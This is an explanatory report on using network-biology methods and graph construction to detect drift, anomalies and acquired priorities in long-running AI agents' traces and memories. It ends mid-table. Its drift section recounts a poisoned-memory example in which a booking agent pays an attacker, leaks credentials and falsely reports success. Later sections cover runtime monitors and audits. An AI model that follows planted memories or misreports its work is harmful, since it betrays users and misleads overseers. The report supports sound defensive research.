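# Network science methods for detecting drift in AI agents' memory and actions

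## Agents that keep records, and three methods from network biology

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Some agents now run for days or weeks, and these usually leave a log of what they did and a store of notes they can consult later. An analyst can draw either record as a graph, a set of items with links between them, and can then run the calculations that biologists developed for networks inside cells. Three of these methods are module detection (finding densely linked groups), centrality (ranking items by their position in the network) and perturbation (removing a part to see what else changes). It is an open question whether they can show that an agent has drifted from its task, behaves abnormally or has acquired priorities nobody gave it. Most of the evidence on agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

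### What a long-running agent records

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on the same large software project over a week of sessions. With memory, it starts from the known trouble spots, but without notes it has to relearn the directories every Monday and may repeat a fix that broke the build the previous Friday.

Suppose this assistant stays in use for months, and a developer asks it to repair a failing login test. It reads a settings file, edits some code and runs the test. Each of these actions is a tool call, which is a request to outside software. A trace is the ordered record of the steps, calls and results in one run. Before the session ends, the assistant writes a note to a file saying that the login test fails when the cache is empty. An agent's persistent memory is the text it stores in one session and can retrieve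 in later ones.

The model's own parameters stay fixed while it works, so the note can affect a later session only by coming back as input. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write a single decision as

a = π(o, m, Q)

where a is the next action, π the agent's policy (in practice, the language model), o what the agent currently observes, m the text retrieved from memory and Q the task. They divide the upkeep of memory into three operations. Formation selects what to keep from tool outputs, reasoning and feedback. Evolution merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless. Retrieval builds a query from the current observation and the task, and returns the text that matches. When the developer reports another login failure some weeks later, a search of the store might return the cache note and four others. The model reads all five together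 with the new report, and fills the cache before it runs anything.

Some systems retrieve memories once, at the start of a task, and others before every action. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing memory systems, distinguishes three ways that memories reach the model: tools that the model itself calls, surrounding software that inserts memories automatically, and deeper integrations that manage everything the model reads. The difference matters to anyone studying the records afterwards, because a memory tool call appears in the trace as a step and an automatic insertion may not. When logs omit the retrieved memories, *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs them by running the same retrieval again.

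Du stresses that the arrangement is a loop. The agent's actions determine what it records, and those records shape its next actions, so one bad entry can affect many later steps.

### The senses of "drift"

Researchers use the word "drift" for several different failures. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful classification. It proposes the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework, a scheme for controlling what agents may write to memory and read from it. The paper is conceptual, reports no experiments, and lists three kinds of drift.

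Semantic drift is the movement of stored facts away from the truth, mostly through repeated summarising. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a record that a user likes mildly spicy food is rewritten to say that the user likes spicy food, and then that the user loves very spicy food, until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. Summarising can also remove facts entirely. Du describes an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and summarises as it goes. After a week, it has compressed 350 turns through at least three rounds of summarising. Rare but important details tend to be lost by the third round, such as an instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly.

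Lam and colleagues measure semantic drift as one minus the similarity between the embeddings of the current memory and a true reference. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. In practice, an unaltered log of raw observations has to stand in for the true reference. The measure is probably also insensitive to small changes, such as the loss of one short prohibition from a long memory.

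Procedural drift occurs when a poor habit becomes routine. For example, an agent that once found a convoluted workaround for a simple software call may store it as the standard method and never try the direct call again. Goal drift, which the taxonomy also calls role drift, occurs when biases that have built up in memory shift an agent's behaviour away from its original instructions.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory drift" in a fourth sense, where one adversarial or misleading memory diverts a single action. In its example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories before it searches and pays. One looks suspicious but is harmless. The agent instead follows a routine-looking memory that supplies an attacker's payment address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. Lam and colleagues would class this as memory poisoning, a safety problem,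 rather than drift. But the effect does not require an attacker. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared matched tool calls made with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories, and counted only the degradation beyond what neutral memories caused. Biased memories degraded the calls of every model tested.

Papers use the terms for drift differently. *Agent Drift* (2026) lists semantic, coordination and behavioral drift, though the 342 cases behind this list are projections, not observations. Its example of semantic drift is a financial analysis agent whose reports shift, unprompted, from the language of risk to the language of opportunity. That looks more like goal drift under Lam and colleagues' definitions. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses "drift" for any single step that leaves the task. *Can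 an LLM Induce a Graph?* (2025) uses "memory drift" for a score of the relations a model forgets or invents when it reads a long text. The score does not measure stored memory.

A workable general definition of drift is a lasting change in an agent's memory or behaviour that its tasks and instructions do not account for. This covers semantic, procedural and goal drift, as well as a single bad memory that the agent keeps retrieving. The definition is hard to apply because an agent can have a good reason to change its memory, such as overwriting an address when a user moves house. Lam and colleagues concede that telling drift from a legitimate update is unsolved.

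### Graphs, null models and AUROC

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In one short run, the debugging assistant reads the settings (A), edits the code (B), runs the test (C), edits again (B), tests again (C) and writes a note (D). With one node for each distinct action and an edge from each action to the next, the run becomes a graph with four nodes and four edges: A→B, B→C, C→B and C→D. The arrows show direction. The edge B→C has weight 2 because the assistant went from editing to testing twice, and the other edges have weight 1. A node's degree is the number of edges connected to it, so B and C have degree 3, and A and D have degree 1. A node with far more edges than most is called a hub. An edge could instead mean that one step used another's output, or that two memories resemble each other, and this choice changes what the graph can show.

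Graphs are appealing partly because they are much shorter than the logs. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes a tool that draws coding agents' traces in much this way, merging repeated actions into shared nodes. Across 3,973 traces, the raw logs averaged 35,664 lines, and the graphs averaged about 35 nodes and 50 edges. Loops and backtracking are easy to see in a graph that small, but 35 nodes is very little data for statistical methods that biologists apply to networks with thousands of nodes.

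Any graph has some structure by chance. To avoid mistaking it for a finding, analysts usually compare the graph with a null model, a random graph that keeps chosen properties of the real one. Degree-matched rewiring produces one common kind. An analyst picks two edges, say A–B and C–D, swaps their ends to get A–D and C–B, and repeats this many times. This randomizes which nodes are linked but keeps each node's degree. The degrees alone can explain any structure that remains in the rewired graph.

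*GDS Agent for Graph Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) presents an AI agent that runs graph analyses and includes an example from a map of a brain. In that map, 97.5% of the neurons belong to one linked network. The typical figure for comparable random networks is 97.6%, so the high percentage is not distinctive of the brain. In the same analysis, Leiden, a standard module-finding algorithm, returned 42 communities on a random network, with a modularity of 0.12. Modularity is the share of edges that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance, so 0.12 is low, but the list of communities alone would not show this.

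A method meant to detect bad runs needs a different measure, usually AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC can overstate how much a graph's structure helps, since longer runs make bigger graphs and may also fail more often. *GRADE* (2026), a study of graphs built from agent traces, therefore judges the more resource-intensive part of its graph, the edges that record which step relied on which, only by the AUROC it adds to simple counts of the run's size.

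### From cells to agents

A cell has thousands of kinds of interacting parts. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and humans have about 20,000 that code for proteins. A complete genome sequence does not directly show which proteins work together or which ones the cell could do without. When laboratories began to measure protein interactions by the thousand, around 2000, biologists drew them as graphs and looked for answers to these questions in the pattern of links.

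Biologists use module detection to find groups of proteins that carry out one function together. Applying it to an agent assumes that a densely linked group of memories or tool calls belongs to one project, habit or concern. If so, module detection could pick up procedural drift when a workaround becomes a recurring cluster of calls, and perhaps goal drift when memories cluster around a subject no task required. It would probably miss much semantic drift, such as a note about liking mildly spicy food becoming one about loving very spicy food, because the two notes have nearly the same neighbours.

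Biologists use centrality to predict which proteins a cell needs to survive. They reason that more depends on a protein if it has many partners or connects separate groups. The corresponding claim for an agent would be that a central memory or step steers much of its behaviour. A workaround or topic that rises in the centrality ranking over several weeks might be a sign of procedural or goal drift. Centrality seems poorly suited to finding a single bad memory, such as a wrong payment address, because the memory has to come up only once to cause harm.

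In a perturbation experiment, biologists delete or silence a gene and see what the cell can no longer do. With an agent, the analyst removes a memory or a step, reruns the agent and compares the two runs. This directly tests whether a single memory diverted the agent. It can also check a claim from either of the other methods, because removing a cluster that supposedly holds an unwanted goal should change what the agent does. For semantic drift, the analyst instead replaces a summary with the original record. All these pairings of method and drift are inferences from how the methods work, not results.

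*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) takes the analogy further, setting out a formal correspondence between genes and agent capabilities and treating groups of agents as tissues. Diagnosis requires only that links in the record provide information about function, and in this respect agents differ from cells in two ways that help the analyst.

An agent's memories are readable text, and researchers can often rerun an agent from the same starting point with one thing changed. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used both properties in *Is this machine playing?*. They gave thirteen copies of a coding agent a simulated body on a digital island for thirty hours each, with no assigned goal. The island and the agents' context reset every hour, and only the agents' files, including their written memories, carried over. The researchers then edited the files and tested the agents on building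 tasks. One agent had noted that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this, the number of towers it built fell from six to two on average, while its scores on three other tasks did not change. Another agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed that belief.

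The researchers read the notes, formed a guess and tested it, all without using a graph. A graph method has to do better than this, and it is more useful when the store is too large to read through or when the harmful entry looks ordinary, as the payment address did in Pan and colleagues' booking example.

Pan and colleagues point out that testing each of K retrieved memories by rerunning the agent takes K replays of everything downstream, and that a fair comparison requires the same saved agent, tool state, environment and random seed in both branches. An assistant that has already emailed a client cannot take the email back, so its replay needs a simulated mailbox. Neither record contains the model itself. Cloos and colleagues could trace differences between agents to the files because every copy ran on the same model. A tendency that comes from the model's training and that the agent never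 writes down would have no node in the memory graph, though it might still show in the pattern of actions.

### What researchers have tried so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply module detection, centrality and perturbation together to one long-running agent, though the field moves so quickly that one could easily have gone unnoticed.

The closest work to the first two methods on a single long run is *Agentic Deep Graph Reasoning Yields Self-Organizing Knowledge Networks* (Buehler, 2025). A language model reasoned about materials science for about 1,000 iterations. At each iteration, the software extracted concepts and relations from the model's reasoning, merged them into a growing graph and had the model write its next question from the newest additions. The final graph had 3,835 nodes, 11,910 edges and a modularity of 0.70, and a few concepts linked its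 clusters. These measurements describe how the graph grew, but they cannot show whether the run would have gone differently without one of its hubs. The growth also doesn't count as drift, because the run was intended to produce it.

Tan and colleagues come closest to combining a graph score with perturbation. After harm has occurred, their audit removes each retrieved memory in turn and replays the event. It also scores every memory by how strongly it contradicts its neighbours in a graph of similar memories, which is in effect a weighted degree. The method does not detect modules, and they tested it on benchmark memory stores poisoned by an attacker, not on an agent with weeks of history.

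Other studies use the same tools for different purposes, and two of them, *STRATA* (2026) and *HeLa-Mem* (2026), use them to maintain memory. *STRATA* groups an agent's stored workflows by community detection and does not delete those that hold a group together, while *HeLa-Mem* selects hub memories to condense into general knowledge. Two further studies look at many agents at once. *Agentsensus* (2026) used only the shared memory store of simulated characters, without the conversation log, to recover the groups in which they had conversed. This is fair evidence that a memory graph can carry traces of behaviour. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) applied modularity and centrality to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each node in its graph is a whole agent, and the graph does not include the agents' memories.

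## Turning a record of actions into a graph

A trace is a list, and the same list can become several different graphs. Suppose an agent books a flight in six steps:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the customer | Customer number C5521 |
| 2 | Search for flights | HB417 at $310, and two cheaper flights |
| 3 | Read the baggage rules | The cheaper fares exclude a suitcase |
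| 4 | Hold a seat on HB417 for C5521 | Hold code K7Q2X |
| 5 | Charge $310 for hold K7Q2X | Payment number P88213 |
| 6 | Issue the ticket for payment P88213 | Ticket sent |

### Execution edges and dependency edges

The easiest graph to build has one node per step and an edge from each step to the next. These five edges are execution edges, and any log that keeps its entries in order already contains them. They show that the agent charged the card after it held the seat, but not that the charge relied on a price from three steps earlier. If the airline raised the fare in the meantime, the booking can fail even though every step ran in the right order. *GRADE* starts from a failure of this kind.

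A dependency edge records that one step used what an earlier step produced or read. Programmers have drawn such graphs of ordinary software since the 1980s, but a program's reads and writes are explicit. A language model takes in a long text and produces the next call, and the trace does not show which parts of the text mattered. The analyst has to recover the dependencies, so *GRADE* grades each one by the evidence for it. An edge is observed if the trace itself shows the access, as when a coding agent edits a named file. It is declared if developers added logging to capture reads and writes that the ordinary trace leaves out. It is inferred if no access was recorded and the analyst relies on an assumption. The weakest assumption is full history, under which every step used all the steps before it.

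"Observed" sounds firmer than it is. According to *GRADE*, an observed edge shows "shared access to a resource, not proven reliance", and the analyst still needs a rule for choosing the earlier step. The paper uses three rules on its six collections of traces. In the coding and web collections, a step links to the most recent earlier step that touched the same file or resource. In one collection of database tasks, it links to the most recent step that produced an identifier it uses. In the other, each important change to the database links to every earlier read, because the trace does not show which read the agent used. The two database rules give very different graphs of the flight booking:

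| Rule for drawing edges | Edges | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→5, 5→6 | 5 |
| Shared identifiers | 1→4, 2→4, 4→5, 5→6 | 4 |
| Every earlier read | 1, 2 and 3 each linked to 4, 5 and 6 | 9 |
| Full history | Every step linked to every later one | 15 |

The second and third rows both count as observed but share only two edges. The identifier rule misses the link from the search to the charge because a price is not an identifier. It also misses the baggage rules, which made the agent reject two cheaper flights but left no text in any later call. Linking every earlier read catches both but adds doubtful edges, such as one from the baggage rules to the ticket. It also loses the link from the hold to the charge, because holding a seat is a change, not a read.

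The rule used to link steps can create patterns that look like agent behavior. In the collection where the rule links each change to every earlier read, the typical dependency reaches back 14.5 steps, and 76% of dependencies reach back at least ten. In the other five collections, the typical reach is two to four steps. Some of that gap may be real, but linking to every earlier read will produce long edges whatever the agent does. No large collection of agent traces has labels showing what each step relied on, so the rules can't be checked against them.

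Declared edges should help, but nobody seems to have tested them at the level of single tool calls. The closest thing in *GRADE* is a set of workflow graphs, supplied by a planner or program, that show how work should pass between agents, not which earlier result a step used. In one group, 74 of 1,051 graphs contain cycles, which is impossible for a record of later steps using earlier ones. Extra logging also creates a privacy risk, because a log that shows which customer record the agent read may also copy the record.

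### Matching text between calls

Tools often return free text, in which case an analyst may look for strings that reappear in later calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) gives an unusually exact rule. Two calls get a data-flow edge if the later call's arguments contain either the first 50 characters of the earlier response or any of its first five words that is longer than four characters. The software skips responses of more than 1,000 characters to avoid accidental matches. Widening the 50-character window to 500 did not change the number of edges, so the edges came from the word rule.

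This rule would miss some links in the flight booking. It links the hold to the charge if step 4 returns "K7Q2X is your hold code", but not if step 4 returns "Your seat has been held under code K7Q2X", because the code is then the eighth word. The price can never match on its own, because "$310" has only four characters. A long list of flights would exceed the limit, which removes the link from the search to the hold. The rule would also fail to match a date that the agent rewrites from "3 March" to "2027-03-03".

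Matching also creates false links. A response that begins "Customer C5521 found" will match any later call with the word "Customer" in its arguments. If the user's request already contained the customer number, the agent may have copied it from there, but the edge would still point to the lookup.

Better matching could fix some of these errors. A program could normalize dates or search the whole response for codes. The missing baggage edge is harder to fix, because string matching finds copied text but misses most cases where a result changed a decision. This limits its use for detecting acquired priorities, which would probably show up more in what the agent chooses than in what it copies. Zavrak's purpose was narrower, and most of that detector's signal came from the text of the calls.

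### When the graph only restates the number of steps

If a log records neither reads nor usable identifiers, one option is to assume full history, meaning that each step depends on every earlier step. The resulting graph contains no information about the particular run, although the assumption has some basis, because the model often receives the entire trace so far before it chooses a step.

Step 1 has no earlier steps, step 2 has one, and so on up to step 6, which has five. The booking therefore has 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges. In a run of n steps, each step can pair with n − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so

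number of edges = n(n − 1)/2

In a run of n steps, the longest chain passes through every step and has n − 1 edges. Two six-step runs have identical graphs even if one books a flight and the other deletes a database.

More elaborate measures do not help. *GRADE* describes a dependency graph by four numbers: edges per step, the length of the longest chain, the largest number of steps that rely directly on one step, and the largest number that one step relies on. It divides the last three by n to allow for the length of the run. Under full history, the first is (n − 1)/2 and the others are all (n − 1)/n, which gives 2.5 and 0.83 for the booking. All four depend only on n, so if they predicted failure, that would show only that the length of a run predicts failure.

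This happened with Who&When, a real benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. It doesn't record reads and writes, so *GRADE* had to assume full history for the benchmark's 126 runs. As a result, the number of earlier steps that a step relied on was equal to its position in the run for all 1,099 steps.

A sparse graph can still have the problem. If each step depends only on the one before it, the booking has five dependency edges instead of 15, but every six-step run still has the same graph. In the six collections with observed dependencies, the typical run had between 0.1% and 1.8% of the edges that full history would give it. Even so, the number of edges rose with the number of steps, and the correlation was as high as 0.96 in one case. Dividing by n reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In the paper's failure-prediction tests, which account for run size, knowing which particular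 steps were linked helped little.

### Graphectory: actions and where they happen

An analyst can record where in a project's folders and files a coding agent took each action, without guessing at dependencies. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses Graphectory to do this, the representation shown in the viewer described earlier.

Each node is a distinct action, defined by its type and arguments, and stores a list of the steps where the action occurred and whether it succeeded. Temporal edges record the order of actions, so they are execution edges. Structural edges run from a location to something inside it, such as from a folder to a file or from a file to a block of code. The software also sorts actions into three phases: finding the fault, patching it and validating the patch. An action's phase depends on context, so running a test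 counts as finding the fault if no edit has been made yet and as validation otherwise.

Liu and colleagues then calculate six measures. Three are the numbers of distinct actions, temporal edges and structural edges. Two describe loops by how often the agent returns to an earlier action and how many actions it takes on average before doing so. The last is the largest number of structural edges leaving any one location, which is high if the agent tries many files in the same folder.

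In one example, the same agent software fixed the same bug with two different models, so a benchmark that checks only the final patch would score the two runs equally. With Devstral Small, the agent's graph had 13 distinct actions and 14 temporal edges. Two of those edges were loops, one where the agent repeated an edit that had just failed and one where it went back to reread the file. With DeepSeek-V3, the graph had nine actions, eight temporal edges and no loops, but the agent entered the wrong folder, had to back out, and submitted its patch without running a test.

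The full study covered 4,000 runs, with two agent programs each using four models on 500 software issues. Failed runs generally had larger graphs with more loops. Graphs were also larger for issues that take human developers longer. However, Claude Sonnet 4's successful and failed runs did not differ significantly on these measures. It read widely and tested its patches several times even when it succeeded. Compared with weaker models, it also showed more of the patterns that Liu and colleagues had classed as inefficient.

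So a graph with many loops can be a sign of trouble in one model and of thoroughness in another. The exception was also the strongest of the four models, so it is doubtful that the pattern holds for the much stronger agents of late 2026. Graph size also varies a lot for ordinary reasons. In *Graphectory Viewer*'s figures for these runs, the average graph ranged from about 13 nodes for one combination of agent and model to about 73 for another, on the same set of issues. If an assistant's graphs double in size over a month, an operator should first check whether someone updated the model or gave it harder work.

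Liu and colleagues also used the graph while an agent was running. In 86 cases that had gone wrong repeatedly, they added a monitor that sent the agent a message if it looped, skipped a phase or stayed in one for too long. The share of issues solved rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain was from two of 17 issues to six. The comparison favours the monitor somewhat, because without it an issue counted as solved only if all the repeated runs solved it. Every run looped without the monitor and fewer than one in ten did with it, but part of that fall is automatic because the monitor deletes the step that closes a loop. The result is still encouraging, since the monitor took less than 10 milliseconds and needed no model of its own. However, the study didn't test similar messages sent at random times, so it's unclear how much the graph contributed beyond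 the advice.

### Merging many runs into one graph

Drift happens over weeks, so an analyst will want to combine many runs. The obvious method, which gives each action one node and adds up the edges from all the runs, can create routes that no run ever took.

Lambiotte, Rosvall and Scholtes (2018), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, illustrate the problem with two paths, A→C→D and B→C→E. For an agent, A could be reading a web page, B reading a message from its owner, C opening a notes file, D writing a summary and E sending a payment. The merged graph has four edges: A→C, B→C, C→D and C→E. These edges form four routes, including A→C→E, in which a web page leads to a payment, although the agent never took that route.

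The reverse error seems worse for detecting drift. If the agent really does read a web page, open its notes and then send a payment, the merged graph gains no new node or edge, because A→C and C→E were already there. This is the one sequence that should worry the operator, yet it only slightly raises the weights of those two edges.

Lambiotte and colleagues explain that the problem arises because most network methods assume the next step depends only on the current node, not on how the path reached it. This assumption can distort modules and centrality. In their example, edges record dated interactions between open-source developers. When the calculation included only paths in the correct time order, one of the lowest-ranked developers in the merged network replaced the top-ranked one as the most central.

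A higher-order network fixes this by including where the path came from in each node. *Memory in network flows and its effects on spreading dynamics* (Rosvall, Esquivel and colleagues, 2013) splits each node into one copy for every node that leads to it. The paper calls these copies "memory nodes", but this report uses "state nodes" to avoid confusion with an agent's stored memories. The notes file becomes two state nodes, "C after A", which leads only to D, and "C after B", which leads only to E.

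Say there are 90 runs of A→C→D and 10 of B→C→E. An ordinary network gives the chance of a payment after the notes file as 10/(90 + 10), or 10%, whatever came before. The second-order network calculates

P(next is k, given i then j) = runs through i→j→k / all runs that continue from i→j

and gives 0% after the web page and 100% after the owner's message. (If a run can pass through the same sequence more than once, the formula counts passages instead of runs.)

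The difference can be large in real data. Rosvall and colleagues studied air travel between US cities, where an ordinary network implies that 6.5% of passengers are back where they started after two flights. The figure was 48% in the second-order network, which uses the actual itineraries. The second-order network's modules were also less than a fifth of the size of the ordinary network's, which covered broad regions such as the West and the South.

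Higher-order models need far more data. In the same study, the 464 airports became 17,983 state nodes. A model that predicts the next node from the last k nodes, in a network with V nodes, can have as many as V^k(V − 1) separate probabilities to estimate. With 35 nodes, about the average for one coding run in Graphectory, the maximum is 1,190 for an ordinary network, 41,650 for a second-order network and nearly 1.5 million for a third-order network.

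*When is a Network a Network?* (Scholtes, 2017) reduces the burden by counting only paths that the network's edges allow, and provides a test of how much history a data set needs. The test fits models of two consecutive orders and accepts the longer history only if the fit improves by more than the extra parameters would produce by chance. On simulated paths through a network of 10 nodes, where the correct order was four, the test needed just over 300 paths to identify it, while two standard criteria needed more than 50,000 and more than 350,000.

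Across eight real data sets, the test selected first order for only two, second order for three, third order for two, and sixth order for journeys on the London Underground. Scholtes argues that ordinary network analysis is justified only in the first-order cases. For the Underground, a ranking based on the ordinary network identified the busiest stations with an AUROC of about 0.69, compared with 0.96 for a ranking based on the sixth-order network.

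None of the eight data sets came from AI agents, and the smallest had 10,939 paths, whereas a single assistant might complete a few hundred sessions in several months. An analyst could partly compensate for the smaller sample by using coarser nodes, such as "send payment" in place of the exact call with its arguments. Scholtes similarly kept only the Wikipedia paths among the 100 most visited pages, because the full network was too big for the sample. But coarser nodes would hide a changed payment address. The test also assumes that paths are independent, which is false for an agent with persistent memory.

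For a single agent, it may be more practical to keep a separate graph for each run and count a few short sequences directly. If A→C→E occurred in none of last month's runs and four of this month's, the operator can read those four traces.

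## Turning stored memories into a graph

The steps in a trace at least come in order. The notes in an agent's memory often have no links at all, so either the memory software or the analyst has to decide what connects them. Suppose the debugging assistant has stored five notes:

| Note | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | The login test fails when the cache is empty |
| 2 | Fill the cache before running the login test |
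| 3 | Priya maintains the login service |
| 4 | Priya approves changes to the production database |
| 5 | Never call the production database directly |

The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) defines a memory graph as G_t = (V_t, E_t, X_t), where V_t is the set of nodes at time t, E_t is the set of edges, and X_t is the data stored with them, such as text, dates or confidence scores. A node can be a whole note, but *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) also describes nodes for single facts and for summaries of many observations, and one graph can mix these types. An edge usually means that two memories have similar text, that a language model extracted a relation between them, or that the same search returned both.

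### Similarity, relations and joint retrieval

To link notes by similarity, software compares their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives typical lengths of 384 to 3,072 numbers. A sentence about a cat asleep on a sofa and one about a dog resting on a couch get similar lists, and a sentence about a falling stock market gets a very different one. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

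sim(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₘyₘ) / (|x| |y|)

Here x and y are embeddings with m numbers each, and |x| is the square root of the sum of x's squared numbers. The result is the cosine of the angle between x and y, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The software can then link every pair of notes whose similarity is above a threshold, or link each note to the k notes most similar to it (its k nearest neighbours). With a threshold, an edge depends only on the two notes it joins, and an unusual note may have no edges. With nearest neighbours, every note gets k edges even if nothing in the store resembles it, and adding a note can displace an existing edge. Under either method, an edge means that two notes are about similar things, but they may still disagree. For example, Note 2 would probably be very close to a note with an instruction not to fill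 the cache.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), HippoRAG, a retrieval system modelled loosely on human memory, adds edges between terms whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Hu, Zhu and colleagues' xMemory system (*Beyond RAG for Agent Memory*, 2026) sorts memories into groups and links each group to its nearest neighbours.

To create relation edges, a language model reads the text and extracts three-part statements. Zep's *Context Graph overview* gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", where Kendra and the shoes are nodes and "loves" is the edge. From notes 3 and 4, a model might extract "Priya maintains login service" and "Priya approves changes to production database". The nodes are now people and things instead of notes, and each edge is a relation that the model extracted from the text, perhaps incorrectly.

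Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) introduced Zep, a memory service for agents. Zep's graph software, Graphiti, keeps three layers: the original messages, the entities and facts extracted from them, and summaries of clusters of entities (*ElephantBroker*, 2026). HippoRAG and GraphRAG also start from extracted relations. GraphRAG finds the entities that match a query, then follows edges outwards for a set number of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends GraphRAG for questions whose answer combines several facts.

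Joint-retrieval edges record how the agent used its notes. If a search about the login test returns notes 1, 2 and 5, the software links all three, although note 5 has nothing to do with the test. *HeLa-Mem* works this way. After each retrieval, it updates the weight of every edge:

new weight = 0.995 × old weight + 0.02 if the search returned both memories

The paper calls 0.995 the decay rate, but its reported weights are possible only if 0.995 is the share of an edge's weight that remains after each update. At these settings, an edge that starts at zero needs at least 28 joint retrievals to reach 0.52, the weight in one of the paper's examples. An unused edge loses half its weight in about 138 updates.

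The edges also influence later searches. In the same example, a memory's similarity to the query was 0.35, too low for retrieval, but its edge to a better match raised its score to 0.71. Each joint retrieval therefore makes the next one more likely, and two memories could become strongly linked even if the agent's tasks do little to connect them. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) adds a language model that examines the memories a search recalled together and may add or reweight edges only among those. An edge in that system represents a model's prediction that the link would help future searches.

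### Structure that comes from the construction

Similarity graphs contain triangles for purely geometric reasons. Suppose notes x and y each have a similarity of 0.9 to a note z. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives the lowest similarity that x and y can then have to each other:

sim(x, y) ≥ sim(x, z) · sim(z, y) − √[(1 − sim(x, z)²)(1 − sim(z, y)²)]

Here the cosine similarity between x and y is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. Both x and y are about 26° from z, so they are at most about 52° apart, and the cosine of 52° is about 0.62. With a threshold of 0.6, the three notes must form a triangle, whatever they are about.

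The choice of threshold can determine whether the same texts appear as a module or a hub. If a summary has a similarity of 0.9 to each of ten notes, and the notes differ from it in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is about 0.81. At a threshold of 0.6, all 55 pairs are linked, which looks like a tight module in which every node has ten edges. At a threshold of 0.85, only the ten edges between the summary and the notes remain, so the summary is a hub.

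Such high similarities are probably common in agents' memories, which Hu, Zhu and colleagues describe as one continuous stream with many near duplicates. If the assistant writes almost the same note after every session, a threshold graph will contain a dense cluster of copies. The cluster could look like a new preoccupation, though it may only mean the software doesn't check for duplicates.

A threshold can also produce hubs from data with no special structure. In *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks* (2019), Cantwell, Liu and colleagues gave every pair of nodes a random value from a normal distribution. Two pairs' values were correlated if the pairs shared a node, which amounts to giving each node a random tendency to connect. They then drew an edge wherever the value exceeded a threshold. The resulting networks had a few hubs with very many edges, many triangles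 and short paths between nodes, features that researchers associate with complex systems. When fitted to a real network of 6,327 interacting proteins, the model roughly reproduced how many edges the proteins had.

The model did not produce communities, and clustering, the chance that two neighbours of a node are linked to each other, fell towards zero as the networks grew. So thresholding alone can explain hubs more easily than it can explain communities. The result applies to memory graphs only by analogy, because similarities between embeddings must satisfy Schubert's bound and the model's random values need not.

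Joint retrieval creates dense groups even faster. *HeLa-Mem* normally retrieves ten memories by direct search, which form 45 pairs, so a single search can link all ten to each other. In the paper's example graph of 23 memories, a hub is a memory with at least ten edges, and ten memories qualify. A memory can reach ten edges after two searches that return slightly different sets.

Relation graphs have a similar problem if the analyst turns them back into graphs of notes by linking any two notes that mention the same thing. Forty notes that mention the user would produce 780 edges. *AtomMem* (2026) links facts by shared keywords, by event and by closeness in the conversation, and it reduces this effect by giving common keywords less weight. The weight of a keyword edge is the total weight of the shared keywords divided by the square root of the product of the two facts' total keyword weights.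 If one fact has the keywords "user", "login" and "cache" and another has "user", "hotel" and "Rome", equal keyword weights give an edge weight of 1/3. With a weight of 0.1 for "user" and 2 for each of the others, the edge weight falls to 0.1/4.1, or about 0.02. But *AtomMem* also gives more weight to keywords that matter to the current query, so the edge weights change with the query and an analyst has no fixed weights to study.

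When a graph mixes several kinds of edge, one kind can dominate. In *REMem* (2026), the average graph for a benchmark of long conversations had about 736 relation edges, 1,082 edges between synonyms and 25,172 context edges, which join short summaries to phrases. Context edges made up 93% of the total, so modules or hubs in the whole graph would mostly reflect the rule for drawing context edges and could hide a change in the relations.

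### Hubs and crowding in high dimensions

Nearest-neighbour graphs have a further problem called hubness, where a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In high dimensions, most distances are nearly equal, so a point slightly closer to the centre of the data can be slightly closer to almost everything. The usual measure starts with N, the number of nearest-neighbour lists that contain a given item, and calculates its skewness across all items:

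skewness = average of (N − mean of N)³ / (standard deviation of N)³

The skewness is zero if the counts are symmetric around their mean, and large if a few items have extremely high counts. Lopez Fune tested sets of 500 random points in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. With more dimensions, skewness rose and small changes to the points had more effect on which neighbours were nearest. These points did not represent any text, so the effect came from geometry alone.

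Two 2026 studies, *HypRAG* and *MINER*, measured hubness in real retrieval systems by counting how often each item appeared in the top ten results for a query. *HypRAG* ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 text passages, and *MINER* ran 8,231 queries on 3,248 images.

| System | Skewness | Items never retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Text: HyTE-FH model, one token's vector stands for the passage | 141.4 | 97% |
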